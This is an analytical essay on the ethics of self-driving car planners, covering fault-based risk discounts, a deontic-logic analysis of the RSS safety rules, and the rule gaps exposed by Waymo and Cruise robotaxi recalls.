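Much of the danger on the road comes from things people choose to do, such as crossing against a red light. The argument for giving less weight to the safety of the people responsible is that it is fairer for them to bear the danger the car cannot remove than for someone who kept to the rules to bear it. Geisslinger and colleagues add that pedestrians might otherwise exploit self-driving cars by stepping in front of them, knowing the cars will stop.

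Children are the most obvious difficulty. A five-year-old who runs after a ball breaks the same rule as an adult who doesn't bother to walk to the crossing, but has not made a choice that deserves a penalty. The planner could set the discount to zero for anyone who appears to be a child. It would then have to estimate ages, and a small adult would get more protection than a tall twelve-year-old. It could also apply no discount to any pedestrian, which avoids the problem but abandons most of the principle.

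Adults can have good reasons too. Geisslinger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Kauppinen's contrast between a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly and one who is running for their life. They reply that a planner can work only with the information that engineers can reasonably give it, and that imperfect ethical decisions are no reason to leave ethics out. That is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but uncertainty about people's reasons should still make the discount smaller. Suppose designers apply a discount of 0.3 to a careless jaywalker, and one in five people who seem to be jaywalking has a good excuse. The average discount should then be 0.24, which is below the quarter at which the earlier example switches from Y to X, so the planner should choose Y.

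The planner may also rely on incorrect information. If its map lacks a new pedestrian crossing, it classifies everyone who uses the crossing as a jaywalker. If it misreads a traffic light, it classifies people who are obeying the light as violators. Such errors would reduce protection for people whom the system already models poorly. Designers can require strong evidence of a violation before the planner reduces anyone's protection, but an error made with high confidence would still meet that requirement.

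The discount also changes how the planner weighs the jaywalker's risk against lost time. If the planner counts only half of that risk, the risk has to be twice as high before the car accepts the same delay to protect the jaywalker. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner will never raise a responsible person's risk without a benefit, but the benefit could be a faster trip for the passenger. Fairness between a jaywalker and a cyclist doesn't justify raising the jaywalker's risk to save time. The planner could avoid this by using the discount only to compare risks between people, and counting the jaywalker's risk in full against time and comfort.

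If manufacturers reward a planner for staying blameless, it may also learn to avoid fault instead of harm. The car that hits a pedestrian to avoid scraping an oncoming car is an extreme example. A more ordinary example is a car that brakes abruptly whenever it is in doubt, since the driver behind normally takes the blame for a rear-end collision. The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to prevent collisions that would be someone else's fault, and RSS also forbids the front car from braking harder than *B*. These duties help, but they don't require the car to reduce the harm in a collision it can't prevent, so a rule about harm has to rank above the rules about fault.

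It is also unclear whether the jaywalker creates the risk. An 80 kg pedestrian seriously endangers hardly anyone else, and almost all the energy in a collision comes from the car. If people who create danger should bear more of it, this principle applies first to people in heavy vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues partly recognise this by giving every motor vehicle some responsibility. The case against the jaywalker depends on the broken rule. Other people do rely on that rule, but the usual penalty for breaking it is a fine rather than a higher risk of death.

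The better-supported uses of fault are therefore limited. Designers can use it to define what a car must not do to others, and can reasonably use it to choose between collisions that would do about equal harm. Courts and insurers can settle most of the remaining questions of fairness afterwards, when they can find out whether the pedestrian was a child, was running from an attacker or was crossing lawfully at a place missing from the map.

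## What the duties imply when stated in formal logic

The RSS rules are short and sound reasonable, but some of their consequences are hard to see. One way to find them is to translate the rules into a formal language and derive what follows. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) did this in *Algorithmic Ethics* and found several consequences that the inventors of RSS would presumably not want.

### Why "ought" needs its own logic

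Engineers who verify software usually write requirements in temporal logic, where □*p* means that *p* is true now and at every later moment. This box can't also stand for "it is obligatory that", because □*p* implies *p*, so a car that ought to stay in its lane would always stay in it. Real cars sometimes break their duties, and designers then need to know what the car ought to do next. Reading the box as obligation gives them no usable answer, because a duty together with its breach would be a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the car ought to speed up and that it ought to stop.

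Deontic logic, which began with the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1950s, treats obligation as a separate notion. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish between saying that a car *will* change lanes (perhaps because it skids), that it *can* change lanes, that it *sees to it* that it changes lanes, and that it *ought* to. They chose the philosopher John Horty's Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a version of deontic logic that can express all four. This logic derives duties from the value of outcomes, so "deontic" does not mean "deontological" here.

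### Duties in a decision tree

In the earlier street scene, the self-driving car can follow the cyclist or pull out into the oncoming car's lane. If it pulls out, it can then return to its lane or stay out, while the oncoming driver either slows down or doesn't. Designers give every possible course of events a value. The values here are invented:

| Course of action | Oncoming car slows | Oncoming car keeps its speed |
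|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 10 | 10 |
| Pull out, then return | 6 | 5 |
| Pull out, then stay out | 4 | 0 (collision) |

One action dominates another if, whatever other road users do, its worst result is at least as good as the other's best, and the two are not equal. The car ought to ensure whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. Following is worth 10 and pulling out is worth at most 6, so the car ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, returning dominates staying out (6 against 4, and 5 against 0), so it now ought to return. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) uses a similar tree to show deontic logic's advantage over temporal logic. The duty to return follows from the same values as the duty the car broke, so nobody has to write a separate rule for it.

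A car with a finite number of actions always has at least one undominated action. A duty must be something that every undominated action guarantees, so the car can never have a duty to do the impossible.

However, dominance does not depend on probability. Suppose staying out is worth 7 instead of 4 when the oncoming car slows, because the self-driving car can then finish overtaking. Neither action now dominates the other, so the self-driving car has no duty to return, even though staying out could end in a head-on collision.

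### Two readings of the rear-end rule

"Do not hit someone from behind" could mean either that a car ought to prevent any collision with the car ahead or that it ought to refrain from deliberately ensuring one. In this logic, a car deliberately ensures an outcome if its action guarantees that outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable.

The readings differ when a car on ice can no longer stop in time. The duty to prevent a collision lapses, because no action can fulfil it. The duty to refrain from deliberately ensuring a collision remains in force, and the car meets it automatically, since it can't deliberately ensure what would have happened anyway. In their 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote that the duty to prevent a collision would remain in force but be impossible to meet. Their definition rules that out, and the 2021 paper reverses the claim.

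The choice also matters in ordinary driving. Over a long stretch of road, hardly any single action can guarantee that no collision will follow, so the duty to prevent a collision would seldom apply. The duty to refrain requires only that the car not make a collision certain. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider this duty more practical because a faster, lower-level controller can then handle collision avoidance. But the duty is very weak. A car travelling two metres behind another on a motorway complies, since a crash is not certain, whereas RSS would require it to brake.

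The car on ice has no duty to brake before the impact under either reading. The designers can create that duty within the logic by giving gentler crashes higher values, because braking then dominates not braking.

### Right of way and the skidding car

According to RSS, "right-of-way is given, not taken". On a natural reading, a car ought to ensure that either it does not proceed through a junction or everyone else has yielded. Suppose a car skids on a wet road and can't avoid proceeding. All its undominated actions must guarantee one of the two alternatives. Since not proceeding is now impossible, they must all guarantee that everyone else yields. The skidding car therefore has a duty to make the others yield. Sounding the horn would be sensible, but the car would not fulfil this duty unless the others yielded.

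If the car has no means of making others yield, the original duty no longer applies either, because the car can't guarantee either alternative. But a designer who insists that the rule hold at every moment must also accept the absurd duty.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace this reading with two duties. A car that does not have the right of way must not proceed, and the road users as a group must give the right of way to someone. The group duty fixes a flaw in the original rule, which would let everyone wait at a junction forever. The other duty does not solve the skidding car problem. "If it does not have the right of way, it does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "either it has the right of way or it does not proceed", so the same proof gives the skidding car a duty to obtain the right of way. A ban on *deliberately* proceeding without the right of way would avoid this, because a skidding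 car has no alternative and so does not proceed deliberately.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also formalise the RSS paper's objection to waiting for a perfect gap before changing lanes. In 2020 they wrote it as a duty that would sometimes require a car to force its way in. In 2021 they wrote it as a permission, meaning that none of the car's duties forbids forcing its way in. The permission fits the objection better, since a car that waits for a larger gap on an empty road delays nobody.

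Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out two rules as too vague to formalise: to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident if that is possible without causing another. This criticism is fair for the one-sentence versions, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define both rules mathematically. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set the equations aside because they were analysing the layer of a planner that picks manoeuvres and wanted conclusions that did not depend on how cars move. Their analysis therefore lacks the second rule, which is the main RSS rule about other people's mistakes.

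### Duties that disappear

If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, most people would say they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use this example to ask whether duties persist, and show that in their logic a duty can vanish after a bad action.

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a self-driving car. Pulling over at once is worth 10. If the car drives on, it can either pull over at the next moment, which is worth only 4 because it would block a cycle lane, or keep going, which is worth 5. At first, the car has a duty to let the ambulance pass. But if it breaks that duty by driving on, its best action is then to keep going, so the duty disappears even though the ambulance is still stuck behind it.

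Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that a duty about the next moment does carry over if the car acts optimally now. After a bad action, they can guarantee that the duty persists only by restricting the model so that, whenever the car can still make up for its omission, all its best actions do so. In the ambulance example, designers could do this by lowering the value of keeping going from 5 to 3. Sometimes a duty should disappear, for instance if the ambulance has turned off, and the values designers assign have to distinguish that case from one where it is still waiting.

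The values also determined the results when Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller for merging onto a motorway. They wrote a model checker, a program that determines whether a controller has a given duty. The car had no duty to ensure that it never collided, because a reckless driver could hit it whatever it did, unless it had already given up merging. Even given that no collision ever happened, the car had no duty to ensure this, since it could not do so alone. They then modified the controller so that a crash required both the car to refuse to yield and another driver to be aggressive. With a high value on yielding, the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. With other values, refusing to yield became an optimal action, the duty disappeared, and the car had permission to drive aggressively.

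Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a version of the logic that replaces dominance with expected value. In the overtaking example, staying out is worth 7 if the oncoming car slows and 0 if it doesn't, while returning is worth 6 or 5. If the chance that the oncoming car slows is 50%, returning has an expected value of 5.5 and staying out 3.5, so the car ought to return. If the chance is 90%, staying out has the higher expected value, 6.3 against 5.9. The car would then have a duty to accept a 10% chance of a head-on collision, unless the designers gave collisions a much lower value.

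The 2024 paper also introduces strategic duties, which cover everything that the best policy guarantees if the agent follows it throughout. Suppose the best policy is to overtake and then return to the lane. As the car starts to pull out, it already has a strategic duty to return. Under the earlier definition it would have no such duty at that point, because pulling out does not in itself guarantee that the car will return.

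When an agent's values cover only its mission, duties derived from them can leave out other concerns. The 2024 paper's main example is a drone that carries hazardous biological material to a hospital and is rewarded for arriving quickly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the reward unchanged and add an explicit duty to avoid a children's playground with high probability, such as 75%. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also keep the mission's reward separate and search for the policy that earns the most while meeting the duty. Their method may settle on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. People can read and debate a duty stated this way, though someone still has to choose the probability.

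Whether a car has broken a duty can depend on the logic used. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) bases duties on what an agent believes. If a car's sensors miss a cyclist and the car pulls out into the cyclist's path, it may still have done what it ought to, given its beliefs. In the logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply to RSS, the car has broken a duty if the tree includes the cyclist.

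### Accidents between other road users

RSS works out a car's response to every other road user separately. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that this effectively permits a car to make accidents between others easier. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind it brake too, and a third driver may then hit the second. A car that suddenly crosses two lanes may startle a driver into hitting someone else.

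Their derivation uses a theorem of Horty's logic, that refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. Suppose a car can choose among three manoeuvres with different effects on two other cars:

| Manoeuvre | Accident between the others | Deliberately ensures it | Refrains from ensuring it | Refrains from refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross two lanes | Certain | Yes | No | Yes |
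| Cross one lane | Possible | No | Yes | No |
| Stay in lane | Impossible | No | Yes | No |

Refraining means choosing a manoeuvre that does not make the accident certain when another manoeuvre would. Refraining from refraining means deliberately avoiding all such manoeuvres, which leaves only the one that makes the accident certain. The third and fifth columns are therefore identical.

The argument is that nothing in RSS requires a car to take account of accidents between other cars, so RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining from ensuring one. Refraining from refraining from an action is the same as doing it, so RSS allows the car to ensure an accident between others.

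This argument is flawed because its proof is about guaranteeing an accident, which is much rarer than making one easier. In the table, crossing one lane makes an accident easier, but the formula classes it as refraining because the accident is not certain. The same is probably true of both examples of bad driving, since the other drivers might still react in time.

The first step is also doubtful. The passages of the RSS paper that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite are about how to calculate limits on a car's acceleration without contradictions. They contain no statement that accidents between others are acceptable. The permission is inferred from the lack of a prohibition, and the theorem about refraining only restates it. Within the logic itself, designers could give such accidents a low value, which would create a duty not to ensure them.

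### A reply on behalf of RSS

The best reply is that rules about pairs of cars also protect third parties. A car that follows RSS does not cut in recklessly or brake harder than the cars behind it have to expect. Nobody collides if everyone responds properly, so other cars that start at safe distances from each other can still avoid a collision whatever the RSS car does within its rules. The formal argument requires the RSS car's action to guarantee an accident between them, and it does not.

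RSS also states its duties as actions that a single car can carry out. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats each vehicle as a black box bound by a contract made up of the same condition-response pairs that Hasuo uses. A car with working brakes can always fulfil a duty to brake at a certain rate, but it can't ensure by itself that no collision happens. Much of the trouble with the rear-end and right-of-way rules comes from translating them into duties about outcomes that depend on other people, so these results count more against the formalisation than against RSS.

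The informal complaint is stronger, because the reply assumes that everyone else can and will respond properly. In *Vision Zero*, Mobileye acknowledges that accidents can happen when hardware failures, sensor errors, software bugs or an "act of god" keep someone from complying. Koopman and colleagues add that changing conditions can make a situation unsafe even though every vehicle has followed the rules. Many human drivers also keep much less than the RSS distance.

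Suppose a lorry is tailgating the car behind a self-driving car, and the self-driving car has to slow for an obstacle. With the values used earlier, RSS requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more and allows up to 8. If 4 is enough, braking at 8 endangers the two vehicles behind for no benefit. This example shows the gap in RSS without a theorem about refraining. Designers could fill the gap with a lower-ranked duty to choose the response that least endangers others. This duty could not conflict with the basic duties, because it would only choose among responses that they permit. Mobileye's proposal to build RSS into driver-assistance systems would also help, by making tailgating rarer.

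### Braking with a car close behind

A duty to protect third parties also needs a limit. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows closely. If the driver slams on the brakes, the car will miss the pedestrian but may be rear-ended. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will certainly be killed or seriously injured.

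Kim and colleagues apply a principle of respect for autonomy to the case. Roughly, nobody may adopt a plan that they are rationally bound to believe is incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Death or serious injury is incompatible with many of people's plans. The driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is unlikely, so braking is compatible with the plans of that car's occupant. Not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, so the driver must brake.

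Physical facts determine which plan passes this test, and Kim and colleagues see little point in surveying drivers about it. They argue more generally that observations of what people do or prefer cannot show what is right. They use an ethical principle to set a condition and observation to check whether a plan meets it.

Their test has the same weakness as the formula about refraining, because it distinguishes only between certain and possible outcomes. A 99% chance of a serious crash with the car behind counts the same as a 1% chance. If the pedestrian had a slight chance of jumping clear, not braking would also pass the test. For such cases, Kim and colleagues have a further principle that requires the driver to maximise expected utility, which takes the probabilities into account. If serious injury to the person behind were also certain, neither plan would respect autonomy.

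RSS also requires the car to brake in the original example, since braking can prevent the collision. But if a lorry is tailgating the car behind, braking hard for the pedestrian makes a collision between those two vehicles more likely. An absolute duty not to make accidents between others easier would forbid braking that hard, and the car would hit the pedestrian. The duty missing from RSS should therefore stop the car from braking harder than it needs to, but not from braking hard enough to save the pedestrian.

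## Traffic situations the rules do not cover

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found a gap in RSS on paper, and robotaxis have encountered other gaps while driving. A set of rules can lack a necessary exception, leave a term without a usable definition, or omit an authority that overrides the rules. It can also leave out a stage of events, such as the minute after a crash, or a concern, such as animals.

An incident seldom shows which of these problems caused it. If a car drives past a closure sign, its software may have missed the sign, ranked something else above it, or had no instruction about closures. The best public evidence is usually the recall report, which is the manufacturer's own account of a defect, often only a few sentences long, submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Waymo's software relies heavily on learned models,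 so a "priority" in one of its reports may not be a written rule.

### Missing exceptions

The British Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A planner given the ban but not the exception would wait behind a parked delivery van until its driver came back. But the exception needs further exceptions, because vehicles stop for different reasons. A stationary van may be unloading, queueing for a traffic light or letting a child cross, and passing it in the last case could kill the child.

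In the United States, drivers may not pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped or slowed for such a bus drove on too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software had features to keep the cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which included school buses. A car waiting for a bus could therefore calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way. The instruction to make room for buses had no effective exception for a bus that was letting children off.

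These features had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. With the new predictions, some cars classified themselves as being in the way, and an existing priority then led to a mistake they had not made before. A reviewer who checked only the priorities before that release would have found no change.

Waymo corrected the software on 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this defect. NHTSA cited a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day. Incidents continued, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further cases in Austin, including two from January 2026. In November 2026, regulators announced a review of the recall because,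 according to NHTSA, most of the incidents in its investigation came after the correction. Waymo attributes some of the early incidents to the wrong priority. Nobody has established the cause of the later ones, which could be an incomplete correction or a separate fault, such as failing to see the stop arm.

Some exceptions to traffic rules exist only in how the rules are enforced. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) asked a workshop in London whether a self-driving bus waiting at a red light should move forward into the crossing to let an ambulance behind it through. Most participants wanted the bus to obey the light. One pointed out that a driver who moves forward commits an offence but probably won't be prosecuted. A programmer can't copy that tolerance from the text of the law, because it depends on the discretion of police and prosecutors.

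### Terms that need judgement

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that causes or could cause danger on the road, or that obstructs or could obstruct traffic. Human drivers interpret this rule as situations arise. A planner needs numerical definitions of danger and obstruction, and the number chosen for one affects the other.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn onto a main road where vehicles pass at random, one every two seconds on average. If its designers define a safe gap as eight seconds, one comes along about every 1.8 minutes. If they choose twelve seconds, one comes along only about every 13 minutes, and the car holds up everyone behind it. Participants in Reed and colleagues' workshops saw this problem when they discussed a bus stuck at a busy junction. They did not want it to take risks to stay on schedule, but several thought it would never get anywhere without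 edging out.

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, tried to turn the whole Highway Code into a program. They took its 307 rules, left out those that don't apply to a self-driving car (such as the advice against tinted glasses) and split others into parts, which gave them 313 coded rules. A car sends the program a description of its situation and planned actions. The program returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it. In a test at a red light, this took about a thousandth of a second.

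One of the Code's rules requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", generally to less than 100 metres. The coded version returns "must" for headlights when a predicate for seriously reduced visibility is true. The program doesn't measure visibility, so the car has to supply the predicate's value. This moves the vague part of the rule into software that the people checking the rules may never see.

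Other terms are vaguer still. A car that leaves a foggy area with its fog lights on receives four "must" instructions: turn off the fog lights, drive with care and attention, do not drive dangerously, and show consideration for others. Only the instruction about the lights is easy to check. Collenette and colleagues say that defining consideration is significantly difficult, and do not attempt it.

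Collenette and colleagues used a simple simulation to show what happens when a car ignores the vaguer part of the Code. One car followed all the program's advice, while another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" instructions it could act on. The second car stopped at red lights and overtook safely, but then stayed in the overtaking lane. When it turned right, it cut in front of oncoming traffic. They would have failed it on a driving test. They suggest that obeying the "should" rules can stand in for consideration in many cases, which is plausible, though they tried only three situations. Following the Code exactly can also look strange. It permits driving at night without headlights on some lit streets, which would worry other drivers.

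### Officers, cones and roadblocks

The Highway Code has an implicit order of authority. Instructions from a person directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. Collenette and colleagues noticed this order but did not build it into their program, so its advice could include stopping at a light even when an officer is waving everyone through.

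A planner that includes the order also needs a rule for how long an instruction lasts. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis to improve their response to people directing traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. This suggests that the software dropped the instruction when the officer went out of view, but the report does not establish this. If so, the software lacked a rule that an instruction stands until someone changes it.

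Waymo's cars have had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo said that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

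Waymo addressed both possibilities with new software that improved recognition, ranked construction zones higher among freeway hazards and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates one incident to 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

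California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from these events. It recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a fix at the end of the month.

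The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280 is called a rolling roadblock or traffic break. Patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, and drivers are supposed to understand that they must not pass. RSS has no such rule and treats a patrol car as a slow vehicle, which another car may pass if it leaves enough room. A planner could therefore have correct data about its surroundings, keep every RSS distance and still drive through a police roadblock. This may not explain what Waymo's software did, because the published accounts don't say whether it recognised the patrol cars as police.

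### After something has gone wrong

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise stated in its recall that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled out of the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator.

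The software had an instruction to pull over after a collision, which makes sense after a scrape because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But the instruction depended on classifying the crash correctly, and evidently no stronger rule kept the car still when someone might be underneath it. Such a rule would have to apply even when it is uncertain whether anyone is there, because the car's sensors have difficulty detecting a person underneath it.

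The models described in earlier sections are of little help here, because they deal with preventing collisions or assigning blame for them. The RSS duty to stay stopped until the danger ends would have protected the pedestrian only if the software was still tracking her.

A car can also begin the right response but not complete it. In May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Because the cars detected the water, a simple failure of perception is unlikely. The software may have ranked stopping in fast traffic as more dangerous than the flood, but this is a guess.

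### Concerns the rules leave out

Reed and colleagues asked workshop participants to imagine standing on a crowded bus travelling at 30 miles per hour when it brakes suddenly for an elderly person in the road. Some accepted that passengers might be hurt to protect someone more vulnerable. When the facilitators replaced the person with a dog, one participant would have spared the dog even if passengers were injured, another put the passengers first, and a third expected the bus to do whatever a reasonable driver would.

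A planner whose rules concern only distances to other road users takes none of this into account. With the values used earlier, RSS would require the bus to brake at 4 m/s² or more for the pedestrian and would require nothing for the dog. Braking that hard could throw standing passengers off their feet. A rulebook could rank injuries to people first, then injuries to animals, then property damage and delay. The bus would then brake for the dog as hard as it could without hurting anyone on board. But the designers would have to know in advance that passengers might be standing.

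The facilitators then added a moped following the bus too closely. One participant preferred to endanger its rider rather than the dog, because the rider was breaking the law. A planner that considered only collisions it would be at fault for could make the same choice, since the rider would be to blame for running into the bus. Most people would probably be shocked to see a human life put below a dog's for that reason.

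Courtesy is harder to write down. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes social etiquette on the road as a set of unwritten rules, which prediction software tries to model. A planner whose rules cover only people and vehicles, not other property, may treat a fire hose laid across a street as a low bump. Designers can add a rule about hoses or about making room for others, but they must also decide how it ranks against the existing rules. In Waymo's cars, an existing instruction to make room for buses caused the school-bus defect.

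### The argument that no list is long enough

These cases suggest a general argument against relying on written rules, which has four premises:

1. Traffic law relies on judgement. Terms such as "safe" and "reasonable" have no fixed conditions for a program to test.
2. Its exceptions have exceptions, with no obvious last one.
3. New kinds of situation keep arising.
4. A rule written in advance is reliable only where its writers foresaw the features that matter.

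It follows that any finite list of rules will sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all.

Lawmakers can partly avoid the first premise by replacing a vague term with a number, which makes the rule easier to check but slightly worse. For example, the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a cyclist only if the cyclist is doing 10 miles per hour or less, so it unreasonably forbids passing one doing 11 on an otherwise empty road.

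The second premise is true of the stopped van, but it doesn't show how much the deeper exceptions matter. If an exception covers 99% of the cases in which the original rule fails, and an exception to it covers 99% of the rest, only one in ten thousand of the original failures remains. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be much worse, but they show that a rule can have endless exceptions even when the first few cover nearly all its failures.

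One formula can cover infinitely many cases, as the RSS formula does by giving a safe distance for every combination of speeds. The "almost infinite variety" of possibilities on the road that Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe is therefore not enough to support the third premise. The premise requires new features, such as a manoeuvre police use to tell drivers not to pass, rather than new values of familiar ones. Such features keep appearing, and a large fleet meets them often. Waymo's cars drive five million miles a week, so they will encounter a situation that arises once in ten million miles about every two weeks. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in a thousand years. Cars with the same software can also repeat the same mistake, as when seven of them drove into closed lanes on one day.

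The fourth premise is the strongest. A rulebook gives every outcome a score, even one that involves a feature its writers never considered. So when the rules fail, they will usually produce a wrong answer, with no sign that the car needs help. A catch-all rule such as "otherwise, drive safely" would cover every gap, but applying it would require the judgement that the written rules were meant to replace.

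The argument therefore shows that some failures will remain, but not how frequent or serious they will be. It also does not favor learned systems, since, as Reed and colleagues point out, no set of training examples can cover every possibility either.

### Rules that yield to stronger rules

Lawyers have long worked with rules that hold only until something defeats them. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion, such as "do not cross the line", which a program withdraws if a stronger rule applies. Four invented rules can handle the stopped vehicle, each stronger than the one before:

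| New fact | Rule it triggers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The centre line is solid | Do not cross a solid line | Wait |
| A vehicle has stopped ahead and the road is clear | You may cross to pass a stopped vehicle | Pass |
| It is a school bus with flashing red lights | Do not pass a school bus that is loading | Wait |
| An officer is waving traffic past | Obey an officer's signals | Pass |

The conclusion changes with each new fact, but nobody has to rewrite the earlier rules. A programmer who discovers another exception adds a rule and states which existing rules it defeats. This approach handles exceptions and competing authorities well. Collenette and colleagues describe how Bhuiyan and others encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a defeasible version of deontic logic. The researchers tried the rules on simulated overtaking manoeuvres and had experts interpret the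 results.

Defeasible rules don't define what counts as a clear road, and they can't include an exception that nobody has thought of. They also lead the program to draw conclusions from missing information. If a lorry hides the officer in the table's example, the fourth rule no longer applies and the car goes back to waiting. That is harmless, but if the officer had ordered the car to stop at a green light, the car would drive on, which is dangerous. The program could keep the last order in force until something cancels it, but the car might then keep waiting after the officer had left.

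Henry Prakken, who studies law and artificial intelligence, examined how self-driving cars could conform to Dutch traffic law. According to Collenette and colleagues, he identifies three approaches. Engineers can design the system to guarantee compliance, give it a model of traffic that may include the rules, or train it to comply. Prakken wants the rules formalised, but calls for a focus on "safe and anticipatory" driving rather than on trolley problems.

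Anticipation reduces the number of hard choices. A car with advance notice of a freeway closure can take another route instead of ending up among the cones, where it may have no good option. One of Waymo's measures after its summer recall was to identify planned construction zones better. But anticipation works only for what a car can detect or look up, and a rolling roadblock gives little warning.

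### Publishing the reasons for breaking a rule

Reed and colleagues propose to guide self-driving cars by an *ethical goal function*, a mathematical description of what a society values in their behaviour. People would write the function, because Reed and colleagues think a system can't learn such values from driving data. A public agency would oversee it, and communities affected by the cars would have a say. The function could differ between places and change over time, and manufacturers could still offer a sporty or comfortable driving style within its limits. A car could then break a traffic rule for a reason the public had accepted beforehand, instead of one a programmer chose in private.

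To find out what the public would accept, they ran an online survey in Britain about a self-driving city bus and analysed 1,502 responses. People rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The bus should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| The bus should break road rules if this avoids a collision | 7.32 |
| The bus should take emergency action for a pedestrian, even at some risk to its passengers | 6.96 |
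| In an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, the bus should put its passengers first | 5.23 |
| The bus may take more risks to make up time after a traffic jam | 3.39 |

The example for the first statement was crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 miles per hour, which is too fast for the Highway Code's exception to apply. It resembles the street scene that Suryana and colleagues showed to specialists, several of whom thought the car should cross. The public seems stricter, although the two studies asked different questions. Most survey respondents were recruited through Facebook, so they may not represent the country. The fifteen workshop participants were stricter still, and mostly wanted the bus to always obey the rules. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule for an emergency vehicle, but most workshop participants did not.

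A simple ranking matches the first two answers. If avoiding harm comes first, obeying the law second and saving time last, the bus will cross the lines to save a pedestrian but not to pass a cyclist. The ranking would need to distinguish between levels of harm, as the rulebooks do, because otherwise the bus would break the law to remove a tiny risk.

A workshop participant raised a case where the same ranking fails. If a traffic light breaks and stays red, the bus will never move, because waiting harms nobody at first and only takes time. Designers could add an exception for broken lights, which lengthens the list again, or give time enough weight to outrank the law after ten minutes. But the bus might then also cross the lines after ten minutes behind the cyclist, which many respondents would presumably reject. The ambulance case is difficult for a different reason: the answer depends on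 whether the function counts the harm to a patient the bus can't see.

A goal function copes better with new situations than a list of manoeuvres does. It can rank hitting a pedestrian as worse than crossing a double white line without a specific rule about such lines. Its writers have to list every relevant value instead of every situation, and there are probably far fewer values. But if they leave out dogs, the function will give no weight to harm to dogs in any situation.

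### Asking for help and stopping

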